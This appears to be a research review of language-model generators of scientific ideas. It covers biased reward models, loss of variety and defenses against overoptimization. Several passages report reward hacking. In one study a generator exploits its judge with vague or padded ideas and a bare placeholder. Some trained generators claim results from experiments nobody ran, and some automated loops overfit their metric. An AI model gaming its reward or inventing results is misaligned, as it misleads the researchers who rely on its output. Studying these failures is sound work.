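The generator takes a highly cited paper from 2025 and proposes a follow-up project. The smaller judge supplied the reward during training, and the weight on the KL penalty was only 0.001. Three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) then voted on whether the trained or the base generator had the better idea for each of 200 papers. The table gives the share of wins for the trained 30-billion-parameter generator.

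| Reward model | Papers from the training period | Later papers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge trained on citations | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| The same model without that training | 73.0% | 70.5% |

An even split would be 50%, so the untrained reward model accounts for 23 of the 31.5 points of improvement on papers from the training period and 20.5 of the 33 points on later papers. Citation training added the rest, a difference larger than chance would usually produce. Most of the improvement therefore came from optimizing against an ordinary language model's existing predictions of what would be cited. A study of bias in such generators would have to consider the preferences a reward model starts with as well as those it learns from citations.

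Like the reward model, the evaluators judged which of two papers would get more citations if both came out at the same time. Their judgments therefore measure how well the generator did what it was trained to do, according to three similar models. If all of them overvalue fashionable ideas, a generator that produces more of those ideas wins more often. Tong and colleagues defend the panel on the grounds that its majority vote picks the more-cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time.

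That accuracy may not carry over to generated ideas. The generators write each idea as the abstract of a finished paper, and the printed examples report results from experiments that nobody ran. An impressive result in a real paper is a good reason to expect citations, but a generated idea may win because its invented result is more impressive. The base generator also invents results, so training didn't create the problem, but it could have made the invented results more appealing.

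The evaluators' published reasons also refer to how fashionable an idea is. In one comparison, the trained generator proposed MarketFlow, a system that would keep updating a financial model as markets moved. GLM-5's reasons for preferring it included "alignment with current research trends", and Gemini 3 Pro's included its "trending, scalable methodologies". In another comparison, Gemini 3 Pro's output described the trained generator's idea as "better-branded". As with the judge's reasoning, these are selected examples and sensible answers to a question about citations. But they show evaluators rewarding trendiness and branding, although the team describes the outcome as better scientific taste.

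Human ratings of the generators' ideas would help, but in both versions of the study, only language models compared them. Tong and colleagues released the first version in March 2026, with 696,758 citation pairs, and later added more pairs and new tests of the judge.

### Predicting citations for a fixed goal

*Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* criticizes that approach because the two papers in a pair usually have different aims, so a judge can do well by learning which topics are popular. Its own reward model takes a research goal and an idea for achieving it, and predicts which of five levels of citations per year the resulting paper would reach. It is right 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing.

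The labels still reflect popularity. The top level starts at 40 citations a year in every area of computer science, so a good paper in a crowded field will reach it more easily than an equally good paper in a small one. Training reduces the effect of this bias because the algorithm compares only ideas for the same goal, four at a time. A bonus that all four receive for their field cancels out, but a bonus for a fashionable method remains if only one of the four uses that method.

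Three language models then judged whether each generated idea was impactful compared with the idea in the real paper. By majority vote, the share of impactful ideas rose from 30.7% for the base generator to 51.7% after reinforcement learning. The share rose under all three evaluators, but their ratings differed widely. After training, GPT-5.1 rated 19.9% of the ideas as impactful, while GPT-4.1 gave that rating to 81.8% of the same ideas. The paper also reports a score weighted by the real papers' citations, but some of the reported scores are lower than the formula allows, so the unweighted shares are more reliable.

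The paper prints several ideas from before and after training. When the goal was to detect faked faces using color, infrared and depth cameras, the base generator described a model in general terms and made no claim about results. After reinforcement learning, the generator proposed a system called MAViT with five named components, each with its own abbreviation, and stated that it achieves "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", although nobody had built it.

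The paper attributes the evaluators' preference to the idea's technical detail. After training, the generator's proposal is more concrete, but it also includes an invented success. This is the clearest sign of presentation bias in the four experiments, though it is only one example. Searching for similar claims in the ideas generated for the 7,472 test goals, before and after training, would show whether this example is typical.

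The paper acknowledges that citations may reflect popularity, institutional advantage and dominant research paradigms. Its evaluators may share these biases, so their verdicts can't show whether the generator learned them.

### Rewarding a match with an accepted paper

Salimi and colleagues trained an idea generator without asking any model which ideas are good. They took accepted papers from ICLR 2024 and NeurIPS 2025, kept roughly the top half by review score, and used a language model to write down the question each paper addressed. The generator receives only the question, and it earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the paper's central method and 0 otherwise. The team reasoned that language models recognize similarity better than novelty.

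The generator learned to exploit the judge, even though the team revised the judge's instructions more than fifty times. It wrote very long ideas, vague ideas that could match almost anything, and ideas full of irrelevant detail. In the strangest case, it left the idea out and wrote a placeholder such as "... the answer part ...". The judge was given both the question and the accepted abstract, so it filled in the missing idea itself while reasoning, judged that idea an excellent match for the abstract, and awarded the point.

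To measure such mistakes, seven experts labeled 177 generated ideas as matching or not matching their target paper. Of the ideas that the first judge rewarded, 85% were real matches. The final judge consists of two language models that debate whether an idea matches and a third that decides. All of the ideas it rewarded were real matches, partly because it was strict and rewarded only 30% of the ideas that the experts considered matches.

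The judge could still make errors despite its perfect score on this test. If, hypothetically, 60 of the 177 ideas had been real matches, the judge would have rewarded only 18, and 18 correct rewards in a row can't rule out a true error rate as high as 15%. The team also used these examples to choose between versions of the judge, which tends to inflate the chosen version's score. A generator trained against the final judge may also find ways to fool it that aren't among the 177 examples.

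All of these tricks exploit fitting error, since the judge awarded points where experts saw no match. Even if the judge never made this mistake, matching accepted papers might be the wrong goal, because an excellent idea that differs from the published one earns nothing. Suppose that for some kind of question, 40% of accepted papers use approach A, 35% use B and 25% use C. A generator that proposed the three in those proportions would match the target 34.5% of the time, while one that always proposed A would match it 40%. The reward therefore favors whatever reviewers accept most often, which would also narrow the range of methods. Journal-tier evaluators like those of Gong and colleagues could have a similar effect if used as rewards.

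The generator is learning to predict what reviewers went on to accept, which may be quite different from what everybody already believed. Accepted papers had to offer something new when they came out, and Salimi and colleagues removed those that were public before the generator's training data ended. To earn a reward, the generator therefore has to predict an advance that is missing from its training data. The team nevertheless concedes that the reward may favor ideas resembling well-known literature over ones that would change a field.

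This is also the only one of the four experiments in which people rated ideas from both the base and trained generators. PhD candidates supplied 30 open questions from their own work, and experts rated anonymous answers from 1 to 5. After training, average novelty rose from 2.83 to 3.43 and expected effectiveness rose from 2.93 to 3.38, while feasibility fell slightly, from 3.29 to 3.13.

The gain in novelty seems to be evidence against consensus bias, since a more conventional generator should have lost novelty. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the trained generator wrote ten ideas for each question and picked the one it rated most novel, while the base generator wrote only one. This selection probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because when language models rated answers to the ICLR questions, novelty rose from 3.77 to 4.14 without it and to 4.28 with it.

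The base generator's starting point matters more. If its ideas were generic, training it to imitate good conference papers could make them more novel while still steering it away from anything those conferences would have rejected. The experts' ratings can't show whether a generator explores widely or has learned what a typical accepted paper looks like.

Earlier systems, such as CycleResearcher, used reviewers' opinions more directly. Salimi and colleagues describe LDC, a 2024 system that used reinforcement learning to match human judgments of novelty and feasibility. When they had experts rate the ideas, LDC scored lower than the base generator on all three scales, including 2.62 for novelty. But the two systems differ in more than their rewards, so we can't conclude from this that training on reviewers' judgments made the ideas worse.

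### Counting biased features before and after training

None of the four studies reports counts of prestige or consensus features before and after training in its main results. The experiments therefore don't yet show whether optimization made research ideas more conventional or more dependent on famous names.

These experiments make amplification plausible. Each generator moved toward what its judge rewarded, and in the three experiments that used a reward model, the KL penalty was weak or absent. If those reward models gave even a small bonus to fashionable ideas, little in the training would have stopped such ideas from becoming more common. The size and direction of any such bonus are unknown. The printed examples suggest that judges sometimes reward trends and brand names, while the experts' novelty ratings suggest that training doesn't always make ideas seem more conventional.

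The experiment by Tong and colleagues already has most of what a direct test would need: a base generator, a generator trained with an ordinary language model as the reward, and a generator trained with the citation judge. Researchers could give all three the same papers and count how many of the resulting ideas mention a leading company's models, use one of that year's most common methods, or claim results that don't exist. Comparing the base generator with the one trained on the citation judge would show the total change, and comparing the two trained generators would show how much of it came from citations.

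Such a test would require few resources. If the share of ideas using a common method rose from 40% to 52%, as in the earlier example with an optimization strength of 1, then 200 ideas from each generator would usually be enough to detect the rise. Detecting a further rise of five points due to citations would take about 1,600 ideas from each. The test would provide a measurement in place of a handful of chosen examples, though a rise wouldn't prove that the ideas had become worse.

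## Loss of variety among generated ideas

In the experiments described so far, judges rated generated ideas singly or in pairs, so the results don't show whether a generator kept producing similar ideas. Better ideas can come with less variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Anderson and others in which people who brainstormed with ChatGPT had more ideas, and more detailed ones, than people who used another creativity tool. But the ChatGPT users' ideas differed less from one person to the next.

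### Variety of wording and variety of substance

Variety within one request is how much a generator's ideas differ when it answers the same request many times. Variety across requests is how much its approach changes from one request to another. A generator that offers the same eight methods for every request has variety within each request but little across requests. Variety across models is how much the ideas of different models differ on the same request. If thousands of researchers consult a few models that all make the same suggestion, a whole field may pursue it.

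Measuring any of these requires deciding when two proposals contain the same idea. Long proposals almost never match word for word, so a generator that keeps rephrasing one idea can score as varied on a measure based on wording. Researchers therefore also sort ideas by substance, for example into families that use the same kind of method. Skobelev and colleagues measure variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same request match. If a generator proposes idea A 60% of the time and idea B 40% of the time, that chance is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%.

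Training usually rewards the average score of individual ideas, regardless of how much they overlap. Suppose one idea has a 10% chance of success, and eight others each have an independent 8% chance. If a model proposes eight copies of the first idea, the chance that anything succeeds is still 10%, compared with 49% if it proposes the eight different ideas. A reward model that scores each proposal by its chance of success would nevertheless give the copies a higher average score.

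### What a taste for familiar text does

One possible cause of narrowing is typicality bias, a preference for text that seems familiar. According to Skobelev and colleagues, a 2025 study by Zhang and others found that people comparing answers tend to favor the ones that are more probable under a base model, even when the answers are equally correct.

Suppose the reward for an idea $y$ is its value $v(y)$ plus α times the logarithm of its base probability, where α is the strength of the taste for familiar text:

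$$r(y) = v(y) + \alpha \ln p_0(y)$$

Putting this reward into the exponential formula for the ideal optimized generator gives

$$p_\beta(y) \;\propto\; p_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)} \;=\; p_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha\beta}\;e^{\beta v(y)}$$

When ideas are equally valuable, the last factor cancels out, and optimization raises each base probability to the power 1 + αβ. If αβ = 2, each probability is cubed, so two ideas with base probabilities of 60% and 40% end up at 77% and 23%, and the chance that two answers coincide rises from 52% to 65%. The effect is much larger when one idea competes with many rarer ones. If the base generator proposes one idea 10% of the time and ninety equally valuable others 1% of the time each, the first idea ends up with 92% of the output.

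This bias can only exaggerate differences that already exist. If the base generator gives all the ideas equal probability, they stay equal.

The formula applies to texts rather than ideas, and an idea's probability is spread over all the ways of wording it. Suppose idea A has 60% of the base probability, spread evenly over 1,000 wordings, and idea B has 40%, spread evenly over ten. Each wording of B is far more probable than any wording of A, so cubing the probabilities would give B more than 99.9% of the output. A preference for familiar text might therefore favor ideas that have a standard phrasing over ideas that the generator produces more often.

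Zhang and colleagues found evidence that α is above zero when people compare answers in general, but researchers rating proposals may have different tastes. The reviewers in Si and colleagues' study preferred ideas that they also rated as more novel, which is a reason to doubt that α is above zero for experts. One could estimate α for a group of experts by comparing their ratings of equally valuable proposals with the proposals' base probabilities, but such proposals would be hard to find.

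### How training chooses between equally good ideas

Generated ideas may become less varied even without the influence of raters' tastes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) attributes this narrowing to the usual goal of reinforcement learning, which is to maximize the average reward. Without a KL penalty, maximizing it means proposing only the highest-scoring idea, however small its lead.

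Sinha and colleagues argue that the same thing happens when several ideas tie for the lead. They analyze a simplified generator that chooses from a list of ideas and learns by small, continuous steps. If $p_i$ is the probability of idea $i$, and $a_i$ is its reward minus the generator's current average reward, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i\,a_i - p_j\,a_j$$

The probabilities appear on the right because the generator learns about an idea only by proposing it. Of two equally good ideas, the more common one gets more reinforcement, so the gap between them grows.

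Suppose a generator proposes good idea A 30% of the time, equally good idea B 20% of the time and a worthless idea the other 50%. Under this equation, by the time the worthless idea has fallen to 1%, A has risen to 82% and B has fallen to 17%. A's share of the good proposals has grown from 60% to 83%, although both ideas earned the same reward throughout.

Sinha and colleagues go too far in claiming that collapse is inevitable. They say it happens even when rewards are equal, but if every idea has the same reward, every $a_i$ is zero and the equation gives no change. In the example, A pulls ahead of B only while there is a worse idea to replace. Average reward is also the same whether the generator proposes A, B or a mixture, so the drift toward A comes from how this kind of training reaches the maximum. With a KL penalty, the ideal generator would keep A and B at their original ratio of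 three to two, but real training may still drift toward A in a similar way, particularly when the penalty is weak.

The proposed correction divides each idea's reward by its frequency in the group of answers. If six of eight answers are idea A and two are idea B, and all earn a reward of 1, the adjusted rewards are 1.33 for each A and 4 for each B. GRPO then makes B more likely. In the simplified model, the generator eventually produces each idea with a frequency proportional to its original reward.

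Sinha and colleagues tested the correction on puzzles with a known list of valid answers, such as all the causal graphs consistent with a set of observations. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model and counted how many of the valid answers it found. On three kinds of puzzle, the model found 16%, 32% and 10% of them after training with ordinary GRPO, and 44%, 90% and 61% after training with the corrected version. Sinha and colleagues don't report the model's coverage before training, so the results show that the correction helps, but not how much variety ordinary GRPO removed.

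The correction would be harder to apply to research proposals. If the algorithm treats every differently worded proposal as a separate idea, each has a frequency of one in eight and the correction has no effect. The rewards must also have a meaningful zero. Two ideas with scores of 1 and 3 would settle at shares of 25% and 75%, but adding ten points to both scores would change the shares to 46% and 54%. Bradley-Terry scores have no meaningful zero, so the target mixture would depend on an arbitrary choice of where to put it.

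### Narrowing when the reward comes from measured results

*REI* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of variety directly. Its generator proposes ways to speed up the training of a small language model. The data come from a public leaderboard where contributors post code changes and the time each one saves. The team first fine-tuned the generator on successful changes, then trained it using GRPO with a reward model trained on both successful and unsuccessful changes. The labels therefore recorded results rather than anyone's opinion of an idea, though people had chosen which changes to try.

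The generator proposed eight ideas for each of 28 test requests. The team sorted the ideas into five families: system-level code, optimizer, architecture, attention and loss function.

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Families among the eight ideas for a request | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Ideas in a request's largest family | 3.9 of 8 | 5.1 of 8 |
| Commonest family's share of all ideas | 42% | 62% |
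| Top-ranked idea in a family that had worked | 39% | 22% |

The ideas became less varied both within requests and across them. Variety in wording fell much less, by 2% to 5% on three measures. The reward model's average score rose for requests from the leaderboard track used in training but fell slightly for requests from a second track.

A generator can score well even when its ideas lack variety. On one request, the change that had worked was a longer cooldown of the learning rate, which belongs to the optimizer family. After GRPO, all eight of the generator's ideas concerned attention, so re-ranking them could not have recovered the right family. On another request, the generator again proposed eight attention ideas, but it got full marks because the successful change happened to involve attention.

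The test was small, and the generator had only half a billion parameters. The last row of the table covers the 23 requests with a known answer, of which the number answered correctly fell from nine to five. In a larger industrial data set, with an 8-billion-parameter generator, the share of requests where all eight ideas came from one family rose from 4% to 14%. The effect was weaker in a third test, on speeding up a compiler for the programming language Rust, where the most common family's share rose only from 23% to 26%.

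Training narrowed the ideas more when the reward model was more accurate. Zou and colleagues added different amounts of random noise to the scores, so that the reward model ranked pairs of changes correctly 55%, 67% or 83% of the time. After training, the most common family made up 49%, 59% and 63% of the ideas respectively. This fits the exponential formula, since noise hides the average difference between families. Reducing fitting error may therefore make a generator's ideas less varied.

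Whether this is harmful depends on how long people keep using the ideas. Zou and colleagues simulated 30 rounds of research. In each round, they drew a family from the generator's output and counted the next-largest improvement that contributors had actually found in that family. The GRPO generator spent about nine of the 30 rounds on families with no improvements left. The simulation was bound to penalize concentration because each family had a fixed stock of improvements. But a real research program can also exhaust a line of work, and the generator that looks best after a single round may not be the best choice for repeated use.

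### Research loops that narrow without training

*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the range of ideas narrows even though nobody trains the model that proposes them. The paper studies automated loops in which a language model edits the code for a machine-learning experiment, runs it for up to five minutes and keeps the edit if a metric improves. The model, Claude Opus 4.7 in the main tests, receives a summary of what has happened so far.

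The number of distinct kinds of edit, judged by the meaning of their descriptions, fell by 50% to 70% over 500 rounds on four tasks. The edits still looked varied because the model kept changing different lines of code. On one task, He and colleagues sorted the edits into nine mechanisms, such as changes to the learning rate. The variety among recent edits was equivalent to about 5.8 equally common mechanisms after 30 rounds but only 3.3 after 300. Raising the model's sampling temperature, which makes its output more random, barely helped. Two other models showed the same pattern.

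A sensible researcher would narrow their ideas somewhat after learning what works. He et al. argue that this doesn't fully explain the narrowing, because after 300 rounds the gains on the loop's own metric were 2.0 to 2.6 times those on separate tests. However, the narrowing and this gap may have a common cause. Once a loop has found the real improvements, the only edits that still raise the metric may be those that overfit it.

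One control suggests that the later rounds contributed little. It picked edits at random from a list the model had written at the start. Its gains on the loop's metric were about half as large as the adaptive loop's, but a much larger share of them carried over to the separate tests. Multiplying each average gain by the share that carried over gives the random method 81% to 98% of the adaptive loop's real improvement, depending on the task. These are rough figures from a few runs each.

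Together, the two studies show that narrowing isn't unique to expert preferences. Replacing experts' ratings with measured results might remove prestige bias from the labels, but the generator might still keep proposing the same kind of idea.

### Which stage of training reduces variety

After learning to predict text, a language model typically goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example answers, and then preference training, in which it learns from comparisons or a reward model. Skobelev and colleagues cite mixed evidence on which stage reduces variety. Kirk and others found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced the variety of summaries but did not meaningfully change the variety of answers to general instructions. Karouzos and others (2026) found that the largest loss occurred during supervised fine-tuning in some model families and during direct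 preference optimization in others.

Fine-tuning can also increase variety. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models typically gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. With enough fine-tuning data, all four came close to the human rate. In a second test, on programming problems, some models initially produced less varied solutions than human programmers, and others produced more varied ones. Fine-tuning moved both groups toward the human level.

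They also prove a limit on how much the chance of two answers coinciding can differ between a model and the people it imitates. The limit is the square root of the KL divergence of the people's distribution from the model's. If the divergence is 0.04, for example, the gap is at most 20 percentage points. This guarantee is less useful for long proposals, because the divergence adds up word by word. If each word of a 300-word proposal contributed 0.01, the divergence would be 3, and the limit would exceed 100 percentage points and so not constrain the gap at all.

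Supervised fine-tuning reduces variety when its examples all favor the same kind of answer. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as an individualist one and a collectivist one, and always rewarded the same side. That side came to dominate under supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning. With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose it on nearly all new questions after only a small fraction of one pass through the data.

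The models also became worse at giving the other side's answer when asked for it, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer that was. If the same is true of research ideas, a scientist who asks for an unconventional proposal may not get one. But the loss was slower when the models answered in their own words, and some could still argue for a view they no longer picked from a list.

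The examples therefore matter as much as the stage, but imitation and reward optimization have different effects when experts disagree. Suppose 60% of expert proposals use method A and 40% use method B. A generator that perfectly imitates them will keep the same proportions. If experts instead prefer A to B in 60% of comparisons, a reward model will score A about 0.41 higher, and optimizing the imitating generator with β = 4 will raise A's share to 88%. Imitation can also limit variety, since a generator fine-tuned on accepted papers can at best become as varied as those papers.

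### Whether preference training compresses the space of hypotheses

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that preference training pulls scientific hypotheses toward consensus. They worry, for instance, that a model asked for new battery electrolytes will return to familiar families of materials. They add that having other AI agents criticize and re-rank the ideas can't restore hypotheses that the model no longer proposes.

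Bisht and colleagues' own evidence concerns variety across models. They asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two natural sciences, and the models converged on similar ones. This is consistent with their argument, but the models also learned from much of the same scientific literature and may have converged before any preference training. Some may also have learned from other models' output. Bisht and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model picked up another's bias by training on number sequences the other had generated. They also describe a 2026 study by Bellemare-Pepin and others, in which leading models scored below the average of the top half of human participants on a test of producing unrelated concepts. A model could score below that average and still score higher than a typical person, and the test measures variety within a single answer rather than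 across many answers.

Convergence across models counts against the explanation that training simply strengthened whichever good idea each generator happened to propose most often, because generators with different starting points could then settle on different ideas. Agreement among 12 models suggests that they initially tended to propose similar ideas or that their rewards favored the same ideas. A preference for familiar text combines the two, because base models trained on similar text will tend to assign high probability to the same proposals.

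The stronger case for Bisht and colleagues' claim is theoretical. Optimizing against a reward fitted to pooled preferences can turn a small majority into near-unanimity. However, the experiments on narrowing used survey answers, values, code and puzzles, and several found the same loss of variety without preference labels. Preference training can therefore probably narrow the range of hypotheses, but it seems unlikely to be the only cause, or always the main one.

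Compression can also be useful, since a generator is supposed to stop proposing bad hypotheses. A fall from 100 distinct hypotheses to 50 is harmless if the missing ones were all wrong, but serious if they included half of the good ones. Researchers could distinguish these cases in Sinha and colleagues' puzzles because they had a complete list of valid answers. Open scientific questions have no such list, and if experts decide which of the missing hypotheses were worth keeping, their consensus bias will affect the count of good hypotheses lost.

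## Why standard defenses against overoptimization can preserve conservatism

Developers have several ways to stop a generator from exploiting a reward model's errors. They can penalize it for moving away from the base generator, combine the scores of several reward models, stop training early or collect fresh ratings. These defenses are aimed at fitting error, but they may also hold back good ideas that are out of the ordinary. The argument has three steps:

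1. The defenses favor ideas that the base generator often writes and that reward models agree about.
2. Original ideas are often rare in the base generator's output, and reward models often disagree about them.
3. The defenses therefore hold back original ideas along with the reward model's mistakes.

Some defenses directly penalize unusual or uncertain outputs. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes the principle of pessimism, under which an output should get a lower reward when the reward model is uncertain about it. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) proposes a penalty on outputs whose features lie far from the base generator's average, relative to how much its outputs usually vary. If the base generator's proposals differ widely in length but nearly all use the same kind of method, this penalty would be larger for an unusual method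 than for an unusual length.

### How far a rare idea has to lead

Under the exponential formula, two ideas with the same reward keep their base ratio at any optimization strength. GX-Chen and colleagues, who presented their analysis at ICLR 2026, point out that weakening the KL penalty doesn't help the rarer idea in that case. To draw level, it needs a higher reward:

$$r(\text{rare}) - r(\text{common}) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{p_0(\text{common})}{p_0(\text{rare})}$$

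An idea that starts out 1,000 times rarer than its rival needs a reward lead of ln(1000)/β, or 6.9/β, to become equally likely. At β = 4, that is 1.73 points, the lead a Bradley-Terry model would give the rarer idea if raters preferred it 85% of the time.

GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula in a small simulation with two good answers. The better answer had a reward of 1.0, compared with 0.75 for the other, but was 6.7 times rarer. The formula predicts that the better answer overtakes the other at a β of 7.6. In the simulation, it did so at a β between 6.7 and 10.

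If a rare idea earns the same reward as the standard one, the penalty leaves it rare but doesn't make it rarer. Unusual ideas can still be common as a group. If a thousand of them are each 1,000 times rarer than the standard idea, together they make up half of the output, and equal rewards preserve that share. An idea's initial rarity matters most when only one or two of the unusual ideas are any good.

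The KL penalty for moving some output to a new kind of idea grows with that idea's distance from what the base generator usually writes. In a simulation in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), the base generator's outputs follow a bell curve, and the optimized generator moves 5% of its output to a new cluster six standard deviations away, which raises the KL divergence from 0.04 to 0.75. At β = 4, the ideas in the new cluster would have to score about 3.5 points higher than the ones they replaced to offset the penalty. The paper treats the new cluster as something to detect and prevent, but the divergence would be the same if the cluster contained a breakthrough.

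### The same penalty limits amplification

A defender of the KL penalty can reply that it also limits the raters' bias. In the earlier example, where familiar ideas start at 40% and get a half-point bonus, a low β keeps them from dominating. The table shows this benefit alongside the handicap for rare ideas.

| β | Lead needed by an idea 1,000 times rarer | Raters who would have to prefer it | Familiar ideas after optimization |
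|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 99.9% | 52% |
| 4 | 1.73 | 85% | 83% |
| 10 | 0.69 | 67% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 50.2% | Almost 100% |

If the rare idea is also unfamiliar, it has to make up for the half-point bonus too. Its lead in merit must then be 0.5 + 6.9/β, which is 7.4 points at β = 1, 2.2 at β = 4 and 1.2 at β = 10. The required lead never falls below 0.5 points, and an unfamiliar idea that is better by less than that does worse as the penalty gets weaker.

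The stronger the penalty, therefore, the more the output keeps the base generator's tendencies and the less it reflects the reward model's preferences. Whether a strong or weak penalty is worse for original research depends on whether the base generator or the raters are more conservative. In Si and colleagues' study, reviewers rated a language model's unexecuted ideas as more novel than human ideas, so we can't assume the base generator is more conservative than the raters.

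Existing generators trained against reward models for research ideas are near the bottom of the table because their KL penalties were very weak or absent. According to the formula, the penalty for an idea's rarity is almost zero at that strength. If these generators turn out to be conservative, the KL penalty is unlikely to be the cause.

Staying close to the base generator may not even reliably protect against reward-model errors. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models trained more conservatively on a fixed data set exploited the reward model more when they later trained on their own new outputs. This happened when the exploitation involved outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on.

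### Whether a KL penalty can keep several good ideas

Researchers disagree about whether a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in which a generator settles on one of several good answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the ideal generator under the penalty gives a nonzero probability to every answer the base generator can produce, and concludes that this generator can't collapse. The proof is correct, but when the penalty is weak, even a slight difference in reward can make a good answer so improbable that the generator almost never produces it.

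Collapse also happens when the rewards are equal. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to produce either a 1 or a 2, with the same reward for both. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one of the numbers. In most of them it was 1, which the base model already produced more often, but in some it was 2. The exponential formula can't explain the runs that ended with 2, because the ideal generator never makes the rarer of two equally rewarded answers the more common one.

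Researchers explain the gap between the ideal generator and real ones in several ways. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes it to the direction of the KL divergence that training in effect minimizes, which penalizes a generator heavily for writing things the ideal one wouldn't but only lightly for missing things it would. GX-Chen and colleagues answer that a flexible enough model can match the ideal generator in either direction, so the main problem is that the ideal generator itself lacks variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers models that aren't flexible enough to match it. When the KL penalty is weak, training such a model favors whatever raises the share of valid answers, even if the model covers few of them. Sinha and colleagues blame the extra reinforcement that common answers receive, and regard the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful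 tuning. Their account fits fairly well with the runs that settled on 2, since reinforcement could have amplified a chance lead early in training.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of every good idea by exactly enough to offset its rarity. The method uses the most probable idea above a quality threshold as an anchor. At β = 4, a good idea 1,000 times rarer than the anchor would get the anchor's reward plus 1.73. In tests on open-ended chat requests, the better of two versions gave 4.6 distinct kinds of answer per request, compared with 4.0 for both GRPO and the base model. A second measure of diversity, based on meaning, showed no gain over GRPO. In a drug-design test, the method found slightly more high-scoring molecules, but they were not clearly more varied in structure.

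For research proposals, the threshold would be a weak point because it relies on the reward model's scores. Suppose the threshold is 3.5 and two proposals each deserve a 3.2. The familiar one gets its half-point bonus, scores 3.7 and qualifies for help, while the unfamiliar one stays at 3.2 and doesn't qualify. The method also measures how rare a text is, so it could reward an odd wording of a common idea.

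### Penalizing disagreement between reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same output. Suppose all four models in an ensemble give one idea a 6, while three give another idea a 9 and the fourth gives it a 2. Which idea ranks higher depends on how the developer combines the scores.

| Rule | Idea with 6, 6, 6, 6 | Idea with 9, 9, 9, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 7.25 |
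| Median | 6 | 9 |
| Minimum | 6 | 2 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 6 | 4.2 |

The second idea wins on the mean and the median but loses under both pessimistic rules. This is the right result if the fourth model's low score reflects a fatal flaw in the idea, but not if the model's training data contained nothing similar.

Penalizing uncertain scores during optimization is justified. Suppose there are two groups of eight proposals, and every proposal has a true value of 6. If the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 in one group and 2 in the other, the highest scores in the two groups will average about 6.7 and 8.8, respectively. A generator optimized for high scores will favor the second group only because its scores are more uncertain. A penalty for uncertainty removes this advantage. If unusual proposals have more uncertain scores, the penalty will fall on them,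 but part of it only cancels the advantage they gained from scoring errors.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these rules in a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. They trained five reward models on identical data, changing only the random seed, which affected the starting values of each model's final layer and the order of the training examples. One rule took the minimum score, and the other subtracted a multiple of the variance from the mean:

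$$R = \text{mean} - \lambda \times \text{variance}$$

With best-of-*n* and up to 12,500 drafts, neither pessimistic rule led to overoptimization, even when the researchers mislabeled a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement among raters. The plain mean did lead to overoptimization when trained on the mislabeled comparisons. With reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules prevented overoptimization only when combined with a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. The KL penalty alone prevented it only at a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

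That result complicates the argument against pessimism, because allowing a KL penalty 20 times weaker could make it easier for a rare idea to become common, provided that the reward models in the ensemble agree about it. If they disagree, the variance rule penalizes the idea heavily. In the example with scores of 9, 9, 9 and 2, the variance is 9.2, so any λ above 0.14 makes the idea lose. Coste and colleagues used 0.5 in their main best-of-*n* test. They acknowledge that taking the minimum can hurt performance because it is so conservative.

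### Errors that every reward model shares

An ensemble of reward models can only flag an error that some of its members don't make. To make the members differ more, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models per task, again with different seeds. The 25 reward models for each task had similar accuracy on ordinary test data but diverged on the outputs of optimized generators, especially when the reward models came from different language models.

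Ensembles of reward models built from different original models worked best. When the largest reward models were used to pick the best of 64 summaries of Reddit posts, these ensembles' picks beat an ordinary summary 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared an original model and 85.3% for single reward models. These figures may be too high, because the evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same data. Averaging the ensemble members' scores usually worked about as well as any other way of combining them, and taking the lowest score was generally worse. Much of an ensemble's benefit may therefore be available without penalizing disagreement among its members.

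Even the best ensembles don't prevent training from amplifying some patterns. In one set of training comparisons, about 8% of the answers were lists, but after reinforcement learning against an ensemble, roughly 50% were. Raters hadn't favored lists, which were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the increase came from a fitting error that the reward models shared. Summaries also contained about twice as much text copied from the original posts. Raters had slightly preferred copying, and training greatly exaggerated that preference despite the ensemble. This report is concerned with the same kind of amplification in research ideas.

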